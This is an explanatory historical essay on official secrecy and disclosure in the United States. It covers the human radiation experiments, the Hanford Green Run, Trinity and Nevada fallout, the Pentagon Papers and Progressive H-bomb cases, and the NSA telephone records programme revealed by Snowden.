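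Clinton apologized on 3 October 1995, but most of the news coverage went to the verdict in the O. J. Simpson murder trial, which came the same day. A year later the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in the cases of twelve people injected with plutonium or uranium.

The 1986 disclosure failed even though its facts were largely the same as those published in 1993. Classification was no longer the obstacle, since Markey's staff worked from documents the department had given them. Names made a difference. In 1986 the victims were known only by code numbers, so reporters had no widows to interview and there were no relatives to sue, whereas Welsome's readers could see photographs of people much like their own grandparents. But her series drew little national attention until O'Leary spoke three weeks later, so names were probably not enough. In 1986 the department that held the records was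 also defending an active weapons build-up and faced the bill for any compensation. By 1993 the Cold War was over and the department's head wanted the story out. With only two attempts to compare, nobody can say how much each change contributed, though the change in the department's position looks more important. If so, a warning that reached Congress and the public in 1986 still depended on the goodwill of the accused agency.

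### What the committee found

The Advisory Committee, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, had fourteen members, thirteen of them experts in fields such as bioethics, radiation medicine, history and law. It had access to documents, including those still secret, and agencies declassified some of the most important ones at its request. It held sixteen public meetings, heard more than 200 witnesses and reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents. The committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments that the federal government sponsored between 1944 and 1974.

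Only fragments of the records survived for most of the experiments, so the committee studied eight kinds of case in depth. Most of the experiments used radioactive tracers, small amounts of material that doctors track through the body, and were unlikely to have harmed adults. Some tracer studies on children raised the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by more than would be acceptable today. In several other studies, patients died soon after receiving large doses.

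The committee accepted that national security sometimes justifies secrecy, and it found some of the secrecy in the cases it reviewed reasonable. It condemned secrecy meant to protect reputations or help with legal defence, but officials often had both kinds of motive. In 1954, managers at Hanford considered closing parts of the Columbia River to fishing because of radioactive contamination. Publishing the measurements might have let the Soviet Union estimate plutonium output, and would have alarmed the public. Hanford released no figures and no warning for many years. Security was a reason to withhold the figures, but it is hard to see why it would justify withholding a simple warning about eating the fish.

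From 1951, presidential orders limited classification stamps to national security, but officials found other ways to keep information from the public. They told researchers to keep certain unclassified material away from the press. To measure fallout in human bone, they used a cover story to collect the remains of stillborn infants. The Harvard Crimson's *Official denied existence of govt radiation* describes a 1950 letter in which an official denied that the experiments existed, when the AEC was publicly promoting isotopes for research on people. Jonathan Moreno, who worked for the Advisory Committee, thought the official was either misinformed or covering up. The committee also found that the AEC had kept some of its secrecy rules secret while telling the public that security was the only reason for secrecy.

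The committee's recommendations on compensation followed from this. It wanted the government to apologize and pay, even without proof of physical injury, where officials had hidden an experiment to avoid embarrassment or liability and so denied people the chance to seek redress. In other cases it required an injury. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes a passage in which the committee said the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later dishonesty.

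### Was medical custom the real cause?

When the story broke in 1993, some people said that none of it was new or secret. Researchers had published many of the experiments in medical journals, and from about 1950 the government rarely classified the existence of such research. On this view, the problem was medical practice, because doctors in the 1940s and 1950s commonly experimented on patients without asking them, whether or not the government was paying. A 1946 letter about the San Francisco injections described them as no different from "the normal experimental method in the hospital".

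This account of why doctors ran the experiments is mostly right. Thousands of the experiments were never classified, so classification cannot have caused them. The uranium miners are an even stronger example of how officials could leave people uninformed without classifying anything. Government researchers studied men in underground mines where radon, a radioactive gas, far exceeded levels known to be dangerous. The government neither required ventilation nor adequately warned the miners, and at least several hundred died of lung cancer.

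Classification explains much less about why the plutonium patients and their families waited so long to find out what had happened. Publication did not help a patient who appeared in a journal only as a code and did not know he had been in an experiment. Officials also knew of better standards. The AEC wrote a requirement for informed consent in 1947 but hardly circulated it, even among its own researchers. In 1950 Joseph Hamilton, who had led the San Francisco work, warned the AEC's medical chief that experiments then under discussion would have "a little of the Buchenwald touch". Deseret News' *1950 memo said N-experiments were Nazi-like* (1993) sets that memo beside the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 standard requiring voluntary consent. Secrecy kept the AEC's consent rule from starting a wider debate. If the rule had been published, other hospitals might have had to argue about it long before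 federal regulations arrived in 1974, though this is speculation.

### The Green Run

Secrecy played a larger part in hiding the government's releases of radiation into the air. In September 1949 American aircraft detected debris from the first Soviet bomb test, and the Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases, so the Air Force needed practice tracking them. But the plutonium plant at Hanford had cut its emissions so much that test flights lost the trail within two miles.

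Early on 3 December 1949, Hanford therefore ran a deliberately dirty batch. Operators normally let reactor fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium, but this "green" fuel had cooled for only 16. Iodine-131, the most worrying gas, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter of it was left, compared with about one part in 2,400 after 90 days. The operators also did not use the scrubbers that usually removed most of the iodine.

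The test released about 8,000 curies of iodine through the stack, which the National Park Service compares with roughly 15 curies from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Including other radioactive material, the total was almost 28,000 curies, according to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) by GAO, Congress's investigative arm. The weather was unsuitable for the test, and the plume stayed over the area for days. Readings on local plants reached 400 times the level then allowed for permanent contamination. Hanford's manager called the risk to personnel negligible but wrote that his safety staff would resist repeating the test.

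The committee thought the health effects were limited. That was partly luck, because nobody in 1949 knew that people, especially children, would take in most of their radioactive iodine through milk. The intelligence benefit was hard to find. A 1952 AEC report on detecting plutonium plants mentioned the Green Run only in a list of occasions when someone had used a particular instrument.

The committee considered secrecy about the risk to residents separately from secrecy about the release's purpose and methods. It found the case for hiding the purpose hard to dispute, since the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures. It said it could not judge whether the government could safely have told residents about the risk. A vague notice would have let people stay indoors, but it might also have prompted questions about why the plant was releasing more than usual.

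Residents had never heard about Hanford's routine emissions either. These totaled nearly 685,000 curies of iodine between 1944 and 1947, about eighty times the amount released in the Green Run. In 1946 a Hanford biologist toured nearby farms posing as an Agriculture Department expert. He held a detector to the animals' thyroids, where iodine collects, while two security agents distracted the owners.

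The secret lasted until February 1986, when the Energy Department answered requests from activists by releasing 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years. Reporters and citizens noticed the odd name in those pages. Senator John Glenn then asked whether there had been other secret releases of radiation, and in 1993 GAO found twelve. Searches by the Defense and Energy Departments raised the number to several hundred. The activists had known to ask about Hanford because it was a shallow secret by then, since the public knew that it made plutonium.

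### Trinity and the Nevada tests

The Army told people who saw the flash of the Trinity test before dawn on 16 July 1945 that an ammunition store had blown up. Five days later Stafford Warren reported to Groves that the falling dust had been a potentially serious hazard across a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He advised holding any similar test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. The Army evacuated no one, and ranching families kept drinking rainwater from their cisterns and milk from their own animals.

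Eastman Kodak noticed the fallout before the public did. Spots appeared on its film that autumn, and a company physicist traced them to packaging made with contaminated river water in Indiana. After Kodak complained about fallout from the first Nevada tests in 1951, the AEC began giving film manufacturers, but not dairy farmers or parents, advance notice of tests and forecasts of where the fallout would go.

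The Nevada tests were public, and many people watched them. Officials sometimes told people downwind to stay indoors, but they usually offered reassurance. A 1957 AEC booklet advised residents not to let reports of wildly clicking Geiger counters bother them. The most helpful advice would have been to keep children off fresh milk for several weeks while the radioactive iodine decayed, and officials could have given it without disclosing bomb designs or test data. British officials took a similar step that year when they banned local milk after the Windscale reactor fire.

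The National Cancer Institute did not publish national dose estimates for iodine from the Nevada tests until 1997, fourteen years after Congress asked for them. A later calculation put the resulting thyroid cancers at between 11,000 and 212,000, a wide range that reflects how much information can no longer be recovered. Estimates for the Trinity test took even longer. In 2010, a study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that radiation in some public areas had reached about 10,000 times the level allowed today, and that nobody had properly estimated what residents ate and drank. In 2020, a National Cancer Institute team calculated that the test had probably caused several hundred cancers. In 2023, a group led by the Princeton researcher Sébastien Philippe used historical weather data and a model of the cloud to estimate that Trinity's fallout had reached 46 states within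 ten days.

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. The law presumes exposure for claimants who show that they were in a listed place or job at the right time and developed a listed disease, so they don't have to prove a dose that nobody measured. It originally covered people downwind of the Nevada tests, uranium workers and people present at tests, but left out the New Mexicans who lived near Trinity. The law lapsed in 2024. Congress revived and widened it in July 2025, eighty years after Trinity, and eligible New Mexicans can now receive $100,000. Sisk (2026) reports in *Bad actors use bogus offers to go after payouts to families affected* that swindlers are already pursuing these payouts.

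In November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that awards to newly eligible people had passed $1 billion. It had received more than 67,000 claims since the renewal and approved more than 14,000. Nearly 50,000 claims were still pending in October (WBAP, *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M*, 2026). The law still excludes some exposed communities. In August Guam's delegate to Congress, James Moylan, introduced a bill to expand it again (Obee, *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*, 2026).

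## What did the Pentagon Papers case protect?

The radiation secrets came out through a footnote, requests for documents and a cabinet secretary who wanted them known. The Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret history of the Vietnam War, became public because a man with authorized access photocopied them and gave them to a newspaper. The government sued to stop the newspaper from printing them and lost. It also prosecuted the man who leaked them. The courts' decisions were much narrower than the victory for leaking that people often remember.

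### The study and its readers

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, commissioned the Pentagon Papers study in 1967, when he no longer believed the United States could win in Vietnam. He hoped that a record of the decisions would help later officials avoid similar mistakes, according to *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019), a history published by the federal courts' research agency. Between 30 and 40 authors and researchers worked on the study until 1969, using Defense Department, State Department and CIA documents. The finished study had 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages.

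The Defense Department made only fifteen copies of the study. President Nixon did not know it existed until he learned of the leak, and he later said that no senior official had read it. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked it, said in 1973 that he had been almost the only person in the country authorized to draw lessons from it. McNamara had wanted the government to learn from Vietnam, but hardly anyone read the study because it was secret.

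The most damaging parts of the Pentagon Papers concerned 1964 and 1965, when President Johnson's private planning differed from what he told the public. The United States had been directing secret raids on North Vietnam for months before August 1964. Johnson then reported unprovoked attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress passed a resolution giving him broad authority to use force. His officials had drafted that resolution beforehand. By September they had concluded that bombing the North would be necessary, while Johnson campaigned for election as the candidate of restraint. In April 1965 he decided to send American ground troops on the offensive and kept the change secret.

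Government intelligence analysts had judged that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Within months, officials considered the bombing militarily ineffective. The first steps of a warning had worked, because analysts saw the problem and told the people in charge. But the voters and most of Congress, who might have forced a different decision, never saw the analysis.

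### Ellsberg tries Congress first

Ellsberg was an unlikely leaker. A former Marine with a Harvard doctorate, he joined the Defense Department in 1964 and helped plan the deployment of ground troops. But by 1967, after two years of watching the war in Vietnam, he wanted the United States out. He wrote a part of the study about the Kennedy administration. In 1969, back at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the Pentagon, he read the whole study and began copying it at night.

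Ellsberg spent more than a year trying to get the study out through officials. He urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to read it. In Congress he went first to Senator William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright asked the Defense Department for the study, was refused, and did not publish what Ellsberg had given him. Ellsberg also gave excerpts to other opponents of the war, including Senator George McGovern, but none of them would release the material.

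Their refusal is hard to blame on the law alone, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in their official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel used that protection on 29 June 1971. He called a hearing of his subcommittee on buildings and grounds, read part of the study aloud and put the rest into the record. By then the study had been front-page news for two weeks. A member willing to take the political risk could have used Congress to make the warning public in 1969.

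In March 1971 Ellsberg gave his copies to Neil Sheehan, a *New York Times* reporter he had met in Vietnam.

### From publication to the Supreme Court

The *Times* printed its first article on Sunday, 13 June. Nixon called the leak treasonable, but Kissinger told him it might help the administration a little at home because it put the blame on Kennedy and Johnson. Attorney General John Mitchell and the White House aide John Ehrlichman then warned that the government might lose its right to act if it did nothing. Nixon agreed to go after the newspaper as well as the leaker.

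The Justice Department wanted a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. No federal court had ever cited national security as grounds to stop a newspaper from publishing.

| June 1971 | Events |
| --- | --- |
| 13 | The *Times* begins its series |
| 14 | The Justice Department sues the *Times* in New York |
| 15 | Judge Murray Gurfein temporarily halts the series after three articles |
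| 18 | The *Washington Post* begins its own series; the department sues, and Judge Gerhard Gesell refuses to stop the paper |
| 19 | Gurfein denies a longer injunction but keeps the *Times* on hold for an appeal; a Washington appeals court halts the *Post*, 2–1 |
| 21 | Gesell opens a hearing at 8 a.m. and rules for the *Post* before 5 p.m. |
| 22 | Appeals courts in both cities hear arguments |
| 23 | The New York court sends the *Times* case back for more hearings, 5–3; the Washington court backs the *Post*, 7–2 |
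| 24 | The *Times* and the government turn to the Supreme Court |
| 25 | The Supreme Court takes both cases |
| 26 | The justices hear arguments, less than two hours after receiving the briefs |
| 30 | The newspapers win, 6–3 |

Judge Gurfein had served as an intelligence officer in the Second World War, and Nixon had just appointed him. He heard government witnesses in a closed hearing and found that, embarrassment aside, they had given no convincing reason why publishing these documents would harm the country's security.

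Max Frankel, who ran the *Times*'s Washington bureau, told the court in a sworn statement that the government classified nearly everything in foreign policy as secret and that its own officials then passed much of it to the press. He described the newspaper's publication of the papers as a large-scale version of this everyday practice. Gesell accepted that officials often used classified material when talking to reporters and that only the volume of papers was unusual.

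### The ruling and its test

The U.S. Supreme Court's joint opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) is about half a page long. The majority held that the government bore a "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint and had not met it. The justices did not agree on what would meet that burden, and all nine wrote separately.

Hugo Black and William Douglas thought no injunction against the press could ever be lawful. William Brennan would allow one only if the government proved that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately cause" something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Thurgood Marshall argued that a court could not ban a kind of publication that Congress had twice refused to ban.

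Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White cast the deciding votes. Both believed that printing some of the documents would do harm, but they voted for the newspapers. Stewart wrote, in an opinion White joined, that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Lawyers now treat that phrase as the working test, although only those two justices signed the opinion. The harm must be nearly certain, follow directly and soon, and be beyond repair, so vague predictions that allies will lose trust do not meet the test.

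The three dissenters mostly objected to the speed of the case. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out that the *Times* had studied the papers for three months and then expected judges to deal with them in days. "We literally do not know what we are acting on," he wrote. Lawyers for both sides could not answer some factual questions, which supported his complaint. But an order that stops a newspaper from publishing while judges read 7,000 pages is itself a restraint, and the government had said a declassification review would take at least 45 days. Justice John Harlan would have limited judges to checking that the subject concerned foreign relations and that the head of the department had personally decided disclosure would do irreparable harm. Under that rule, a cabinet member could in effect have stopped the series by signing a statement.

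### Punishment afterwards

The newspapers won the right to publish without first getting a court's approval. White warned them that the government could still prosecute, and said he would have no difficulty upholding convictions under some of the secrecy laws even where he would refuse an injunction. He thought the Espionage Act might reach a newspaper that merely kept a defence document instead of returning it. Gurfein and Douglas disagreed with him about how far the act covered the press, noting that Congress had used the word "publish" in some sections but not in the main one the government relied on. The Court did not settle the question, because the government never prosecuted either paper.

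The ruling did not protect Ellsberg from prosecution. A grand jury in Los Angeles indicted him for theft and espionage just before the Court ruled, and later added charges and a co-defendant, Anthony Russo, who had helped him photocopy the papers. Their trial began in January 1973.

The case against Ellsberg collapsed because of the methods the White House had used to win it. After the leak, Nixon's staff set up a secret unit, nicknamed the Plumbers, which broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for Ellsberg's records. The CIA supplied disguises and cameras. During the trial, Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman talked to the judge, Matthew Byrne, about becoming director of the FBI. Finally, prosecutors admitted that the government had secretly recorded Ellsberg's conversations and could not find the tapes, logs or authorizations. On 11 May 1973, the trial's 89th day, Byrne dismissed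 all charges and barred a retrial.

Byrne said he would have preferred to let the case reach a verdict. Ellsberg went free without any court deciding whether he had broken the law, or whether the public value of the papers could excuse him. His case therefore gives later sources almost no protection. Its outcome depended on extreme misconduct by the Plumbers, two of whom went on to run the Watergate burglary, which ended Nixon's presidency. In the 1980s the government convicted Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst who had given a satellite photograph to a British publication. *The Pentagon Papers* (Prados, 2011) describes his prosecution as following exactly the route White had laid out.

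### A warning seven years late

The newest document in the study dated from 1968, and the public first read the study in 1971, almost seven years after Johnson's deception over the Gulf of Tonkin. By 1970 polls already showed that most Americans thought entering the war had been a mistake, and the government was withdrawing troops. Readers learned from the papers how they had been misled into the war, but few still needed a warning against it. Ellsberg wanted to prevent another escalation, because he believed Nixon would find a pretext for one. It is difficult to tell whether publication made any difference.

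The same information would have mattered far more in the autumn of 1964. Congress had just authorized Johnson to use force in Vietnam, the sustained bombing had not begun, and an election was weeks away. In later life Ellsberg said repeatedly that he should have acted then, when his Pentagon safe held documents showing the deception. Soon after the leak, he had told an interviewer, "I helped write some of those lies."

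Ellsberg probably stayed silent in 1964 because he still supported the war, not because he feared prison. He kept supporting it for at least two more years. Stronger legal protection could have made the 1971 disclosure safer and perhaps brought it forward by a year or two, but it would not have led him to leak in 1964. A disclosure in 1964 would have required a sceptic with access to the same files, which was unlikely because so few people were cleared to see the plans and most of them were working to carry them out.

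### Did publication do harm?

Erwin Griswold, the Solicitor General, argued the government's case before the Supreme Court. Along with his public brief, he filed a sealed one listing eleven items whose release he said would cause "immediate and irreparable harm". Among them were four volumes describing attempts to negotiate through countries such as Canada, Poland and Norway, with rude remarks about the go-betweens. Other items might offend South Korea or Thailand, whose help affected how fast American troops could leave. The brief also mentioned CIA agents still active in the region, an intelligence estimate about the Soviet Union and talks over prisoners of war.

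Griswold gave up this position in the *Washington Post* on 15 February 1989. He wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication, or even heard anyone suggest that an actual threat existed. He added that officials who classify too much mainly worry about embarrassment, and that facts about past events seldom endanger current security, apart from details of weapons systems. In court he had already conceded "massive over-classification", but insisted that these items were different.

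This is strong evidence because Griswold had good reason to defend his old case. The National Security Archive (2011), a research group that collects declassified records, compared the sealed brief with the history of the war and called the secrecy claims "exceedingly thin even in 1971". Douglas had reached a similar view at the time, when he went through the government's list and found that it contained only history.

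The retraction does not prove that releasing all forty-seven volumes would have been harmless. Ellsberg had kept the four volumes on negotiations from the newspapers because he did not want to disrupt peace talks, so the material at the top of Griswold's list was not published in 1971. Some diplomatic damage is also hard for outsiders to see. Elbridge Durbrow, a former ambassador to South Vietnam, said in October 1971 that four or five governments had formally protested. That was real harm, but much less serious than what Griswold had predicted or the sinking of a troopship.

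The government declassified the whole study on 13 June 2011, forty years to the day after the first article. Until then it was officially still Top Secret (WYSO, *After 40 Years, Pentagon Papers Declassified in Full*, 2011). About 2,384 pages, or 34 percent, had not appeared in the edition that Gravel put into the record (National Archives, 2011). Officials had planned to withhold eleven words from the 2011 release, but gave up after staff at the Johnson presidential library found that a House committee had released the same page in 1971 (emptywheel, *National Archives Spends 3 Days Declassifying 11 Words Declassified 40 Years Ago*).

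### The hydrogen bomb article

The Pentagon Papers were an easy case in one respect, because they were about the past. In 1979 a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, tried to print an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner who had no clearance and had stolen nothing. He had worked out the design from published sources, factory visits and interviews. The design was still Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule.

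The Energy Department offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, and the magazine refused. Judge Robert Warren of the federal court in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication on 9 March, then issued a preliminary injunction meant to last until a trial. The injunction went further than the court orders of 1971, which had only briefly stopped the newspapers from publishing.

Warren reasoned that ruling wrongly against the magazine would damage freedom of the press, but ruling wrongly against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. When one possible error is that much worse than the other, even a small chance of it can decide the case. But the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons, because a judge can nearly always imagine how a publication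 might lead to catastrophe. The Supreme Court's test in 1971 had depended on how certain and how immediate the harm was, in order to block that kind of argument.

Warren (1979) held in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that the government had passed Stewart's test. It is difficult to accept that the harm would have been immediate. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, and feared only that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Any such country would still have needed years, a large industry and an atomic bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb.

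Scientists supporting the magazine also disputed that there was a secret left to protect. In affidavits printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they located the basic concept in eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an expert panel might well find that many competent scientists, in the United States or abroad, could work it out from public documents. The way Morland worked it out supports their view, since he had far less training than scientists at a foreign weapons laboratory would have.

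Warren's better argument was that people had no plausible need to know the technical details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. Likewise, officials at Hanford could have warned people about the fish without publishing the figures. Morland replied that his subject was secrecy itself, because ordinary citizens would leave nuclear weapons to the experts as long as officials could declare whole topics off limits. His article was an argument for public scrutiny more than a warning of any particular danger, so delaying it did less harm than delay did in the radiation cases.

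The injunction failed because other people could do what Morland had done. While the appeal was under way, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Scientific American* ran their own articles related to the H-bomb, according to a Macmillan textbook on the media. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a long letter on the subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* had been under court order for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and published the article in November. Nobody has since traced a country's bomb to the article, although a country that had used it would probably not have said so.

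### Why the born-secret rule remains untested

Once the government gave up, no live dispute remained, so the appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether Warren was right. His opinion remains the ruling of one trial judge on a temporary order. No higher court has decided whether the government can forbid a private person to publish nuclear ideas drawn from public sources.

The 1971 ruling does not settle the question either. White, Stewart and Marshall all stressed that Congress had passed no law authorizing an injunction against the newspapers. But Congress had authorized injunctions for Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act, and Marshall listed that act's penalties in a footnote as an example of Congress dealing with dangerous disclosures. A court following Black or Douglas would strike down an order like Warren's, while one following White might uphold it if the danger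 were grave enough. We can only guess how today's justices would treat the statute, because the 1971 justices only mentioned it.

The government also has good reasons to avoid a final ruling on the born-secret rule. If it sues over an article, every reader, including foreign weapons designers, can infer that the author got something right. If the information then spreads, the government can drop the case and keep the law intact, whereas if it lost on appeal, it could lose the rule altogether. Publishers have reason to be cautious too, since the act provides for prison as well as injunctions. The law can therefore keep deterring publication without a ruling on whether it is constitutional. It is just as unclear whether Congress could extend such a rule to other private research, including work on AI.

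## What did the Snowden disclosures show about secret oversight?

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was also secretly collecting Americans' telephone records. Presidents had authorized the programme, judges renewed it about every ninety days, and congressional committees received briefings. Far more officials knew about it than the few who had read the Pentagon Papers before they leaked. The public learned of it on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* reported it using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

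### The telephone records programme

The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch. Under the program, certain telephone companies had to send the NSA nearly all their calling records every day, mostly for calls within the United States. Each record gave the two numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not the callers' names or what they said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

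The government based the programme on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Almost none of the calls in the programme's records had anything to do with terrorism, but the government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts could trace an unknown terrorist's contacts only if they already had everyone's records. The board called this reading circular and unlimited in scope. The same argument would justify any large collection of personal data that investigators might want to search.

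Analysts were not free to browse. Each search began from a "seed", a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The analyst could then look up to three "hops" away, at the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The board gave an example in which every number has 75 new contacts:

| Hop | Calculation | Telephone numbers reached |
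| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 75 | 75 |
| Second | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| Third | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |

Real people share friends, so the true count would be lower. But the NSA used almost 300 seeds in 2012, which would reach more than 120 million numbers on the same assumptions. That year the surveillance court let the NSA store the results in a separate database. Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even using numbers with no suspected link to terrorism.

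The first stories also described PRISM, which collected the content of emails and other messages from American internet companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The targets had to be foreigners abroad, but the NSA also collected messages from Americans who wrote to them. Judges reviewed the general procedures each year but did not approve individual targets. The board concluded in July 2014 that the core of the Section 702 programme was lawful and useful.

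### A court that heard one side

President George W. Bush authorized the telephone programme in October 2001 without a court order. It later came before judges, partly because of press reporting. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed a related programme that intercepted international calls and emails, and *USA Today* reporters were soon asking about telephone records. The telephone companies grew worried, and the government decided to get a court order compelling them to help. *USA Today* published its story on 11 May 2006, but the government did not confirm it. Judge Malcolm Howard of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court signed the first order on 24 May.

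The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven federal judges and normally heard only from government lawyers. Ordinary judges also hear one side before issuing a search warrant, but a defendant can contest the search later. People under surveillance approved by this court almost never could, and its orders barred the telephone companies from telling anyone. Former judges of the court told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that they were comfortable hearing one side on individual warrants, but would have made better decisions about new programmes if they had heard opposing arguments.

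The legal memo in the government's first application left out issues that an opponent might have raised. It did not discuss the fact that Section 215 let the FBI, not the NSA, receive records, or whether a court could order companies to hand over records that did not exist yet. It also did not mention a separate privacy law that barred telephone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. The government raised that law with the court only in late 2008. Howard's ten-page order contained no legal reasoning, and the first judicial opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the programme came in August 2013, almost three months after the leak.

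The court also relied on the government to report violations. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that an NSA system had been checking incoming records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the required standard of suspicion. The NSA said it had thought the rule applied only to archived data. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The agency's director told the court that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. For six months Walton made analysts get the court's permission for each number they searched, but he let the collection continue because officials had sworn it was vital.

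The Justice Department had reported the problem promptly, and the board found no evidence of bad faith. Still, the judges had relied on inaccurate descriptions for more than two years and had few ways to discover the error themselves.

### What Congress knew

In early 2006 Congress publicly debated the scope of Section 215 while government lawyers were secretly planning to base the programme on it. Congress extended the section in 2010 and 2011. By then the intelligence and judiciary committees had received the first court order and the application for it. Other members could read at most a five-page paper, in a secure room, without making copies or taking notes away. The paper disclosed that the NSA was collecting records of "substantially all" calls handled by certain companies, but it contained no legal analysis and did not explain how many people one search could reach. In 2011 the House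 intelligence committee did not pass the paper on to other representatives.

The government later argued that by extending the law, Congress had endorsed the government's reading of it. The board rejected this argument, partly because most members of Congress had been unable to read the interpretation they had supposedly endorsed. On 24 July 2013, after the leak, the House came within twelve votes of cutting off funds for the programme, which suggests how much the secrecy had mattered.

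In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, but he could not say what the interpretation was. At an open hearing on 12 March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper replied "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly."

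Clapper's answer to Wyden was false. Wyden's staff had sent Clapper the question a day earlier and afterwards gave him a chance to correct the answer, but the public record stayed wrong until the leak in June. Clapper then described his reply as the "least untruthful" one he could give, and later apologized and said he had not been thinking of Section 215. Nobody prosecuted him. Wyden could have contradicted him on the Senate floor under the same constitutional protection that Senator Gravel used for the Pentagon Papers, but he would have risked punishment by the Senate and losing his committee seat.

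### Nobody could prove they were being watched

Lawsuits were another way to test secret surveillance, but on 26 February 2013 the Supreme Court had made them much harder to bring. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. To have standing in federal court, they had to show an actual or imminent injury. They regularly contacted foreigners whom the NSA might well target, but the list of targets was secret.

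The justices dismissed the case by five votes to four. According to a later ruling quoted in emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015), they reasoned that the plaintiffs' claim depended on a "speculative chain of possibilities". The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this particular law to do it, get the court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' own messages among them.

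The government had assured the justices that the law could still be challenged in court, because prosecutors had to tell defendants when evidence came from this surveillance. In October 2013 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department had not been notifying defendants in cases where the surveillance had only led investigators to other evidence.

### The insiders who complained first

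Several NSA insiders had tried official channels a decade before Snowden. In September 2002 three recently retired officials, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA as a House intelligence committee staffer, joined them. They said the agency was wasting huge sums on Trailblazer, a system for sifting digital communications, after rejecting a cheaper system that its own staff had built with privacy protections. Thomas Drake, who was still a senior official at the NSA at the time, helped the investigators.

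The inspector general's report, completed in 2004, largely supported the complaint but was classified. The NSA later abandoned Trailblazer. Roark had separately raised objections to the domestic surveillance with her committee's leaders and the NSA's director, without success.

In July 2007 FBI agents looking for the source of the 2005 *New York Times* story searched the homes of all four complainants. Prosecutors never charged any of them. One of the real sources was Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer. The FBI searched Drake's home that November. Drake had given a *Baltimore Sun* reporter information about waste at the NSA, which he maintains was unclassified. In 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act, which carried up to 35 years in prison in total. The case collapsed days before the trial in June 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour,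 exceeding his authorized use of a computer. He received probation and community service. By then he had lost his NSA career and was working in an Apple store.

These cases do not prove that the government punished people for using official channels. The formal complaint was about waste, and Drake's contact with a reporter would have put him at risk even if he had never helped the inspector general. But John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had revealed Drake's role to the Justice Department. NSA employees who followed the news could also see that the FBI had searched the homes of all five people who had helped with the internal complaint. Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going to the press.

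### Did Snowden raise concerns?

Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) found no evidence for this. The closest thing to such a report was an email he sent to NSA lawyers in April 2013, asking whether a training course was wrong to rank executive orders equally with statutes. A lawyer replied that executive orders could not override a statute, and Snowden did not write back. By then he had been copying files for about nine months. The mass copying began eight months before Clapper's testimony, which Snowden has called his "breaking point", and he had also contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald before it, in December 2012.

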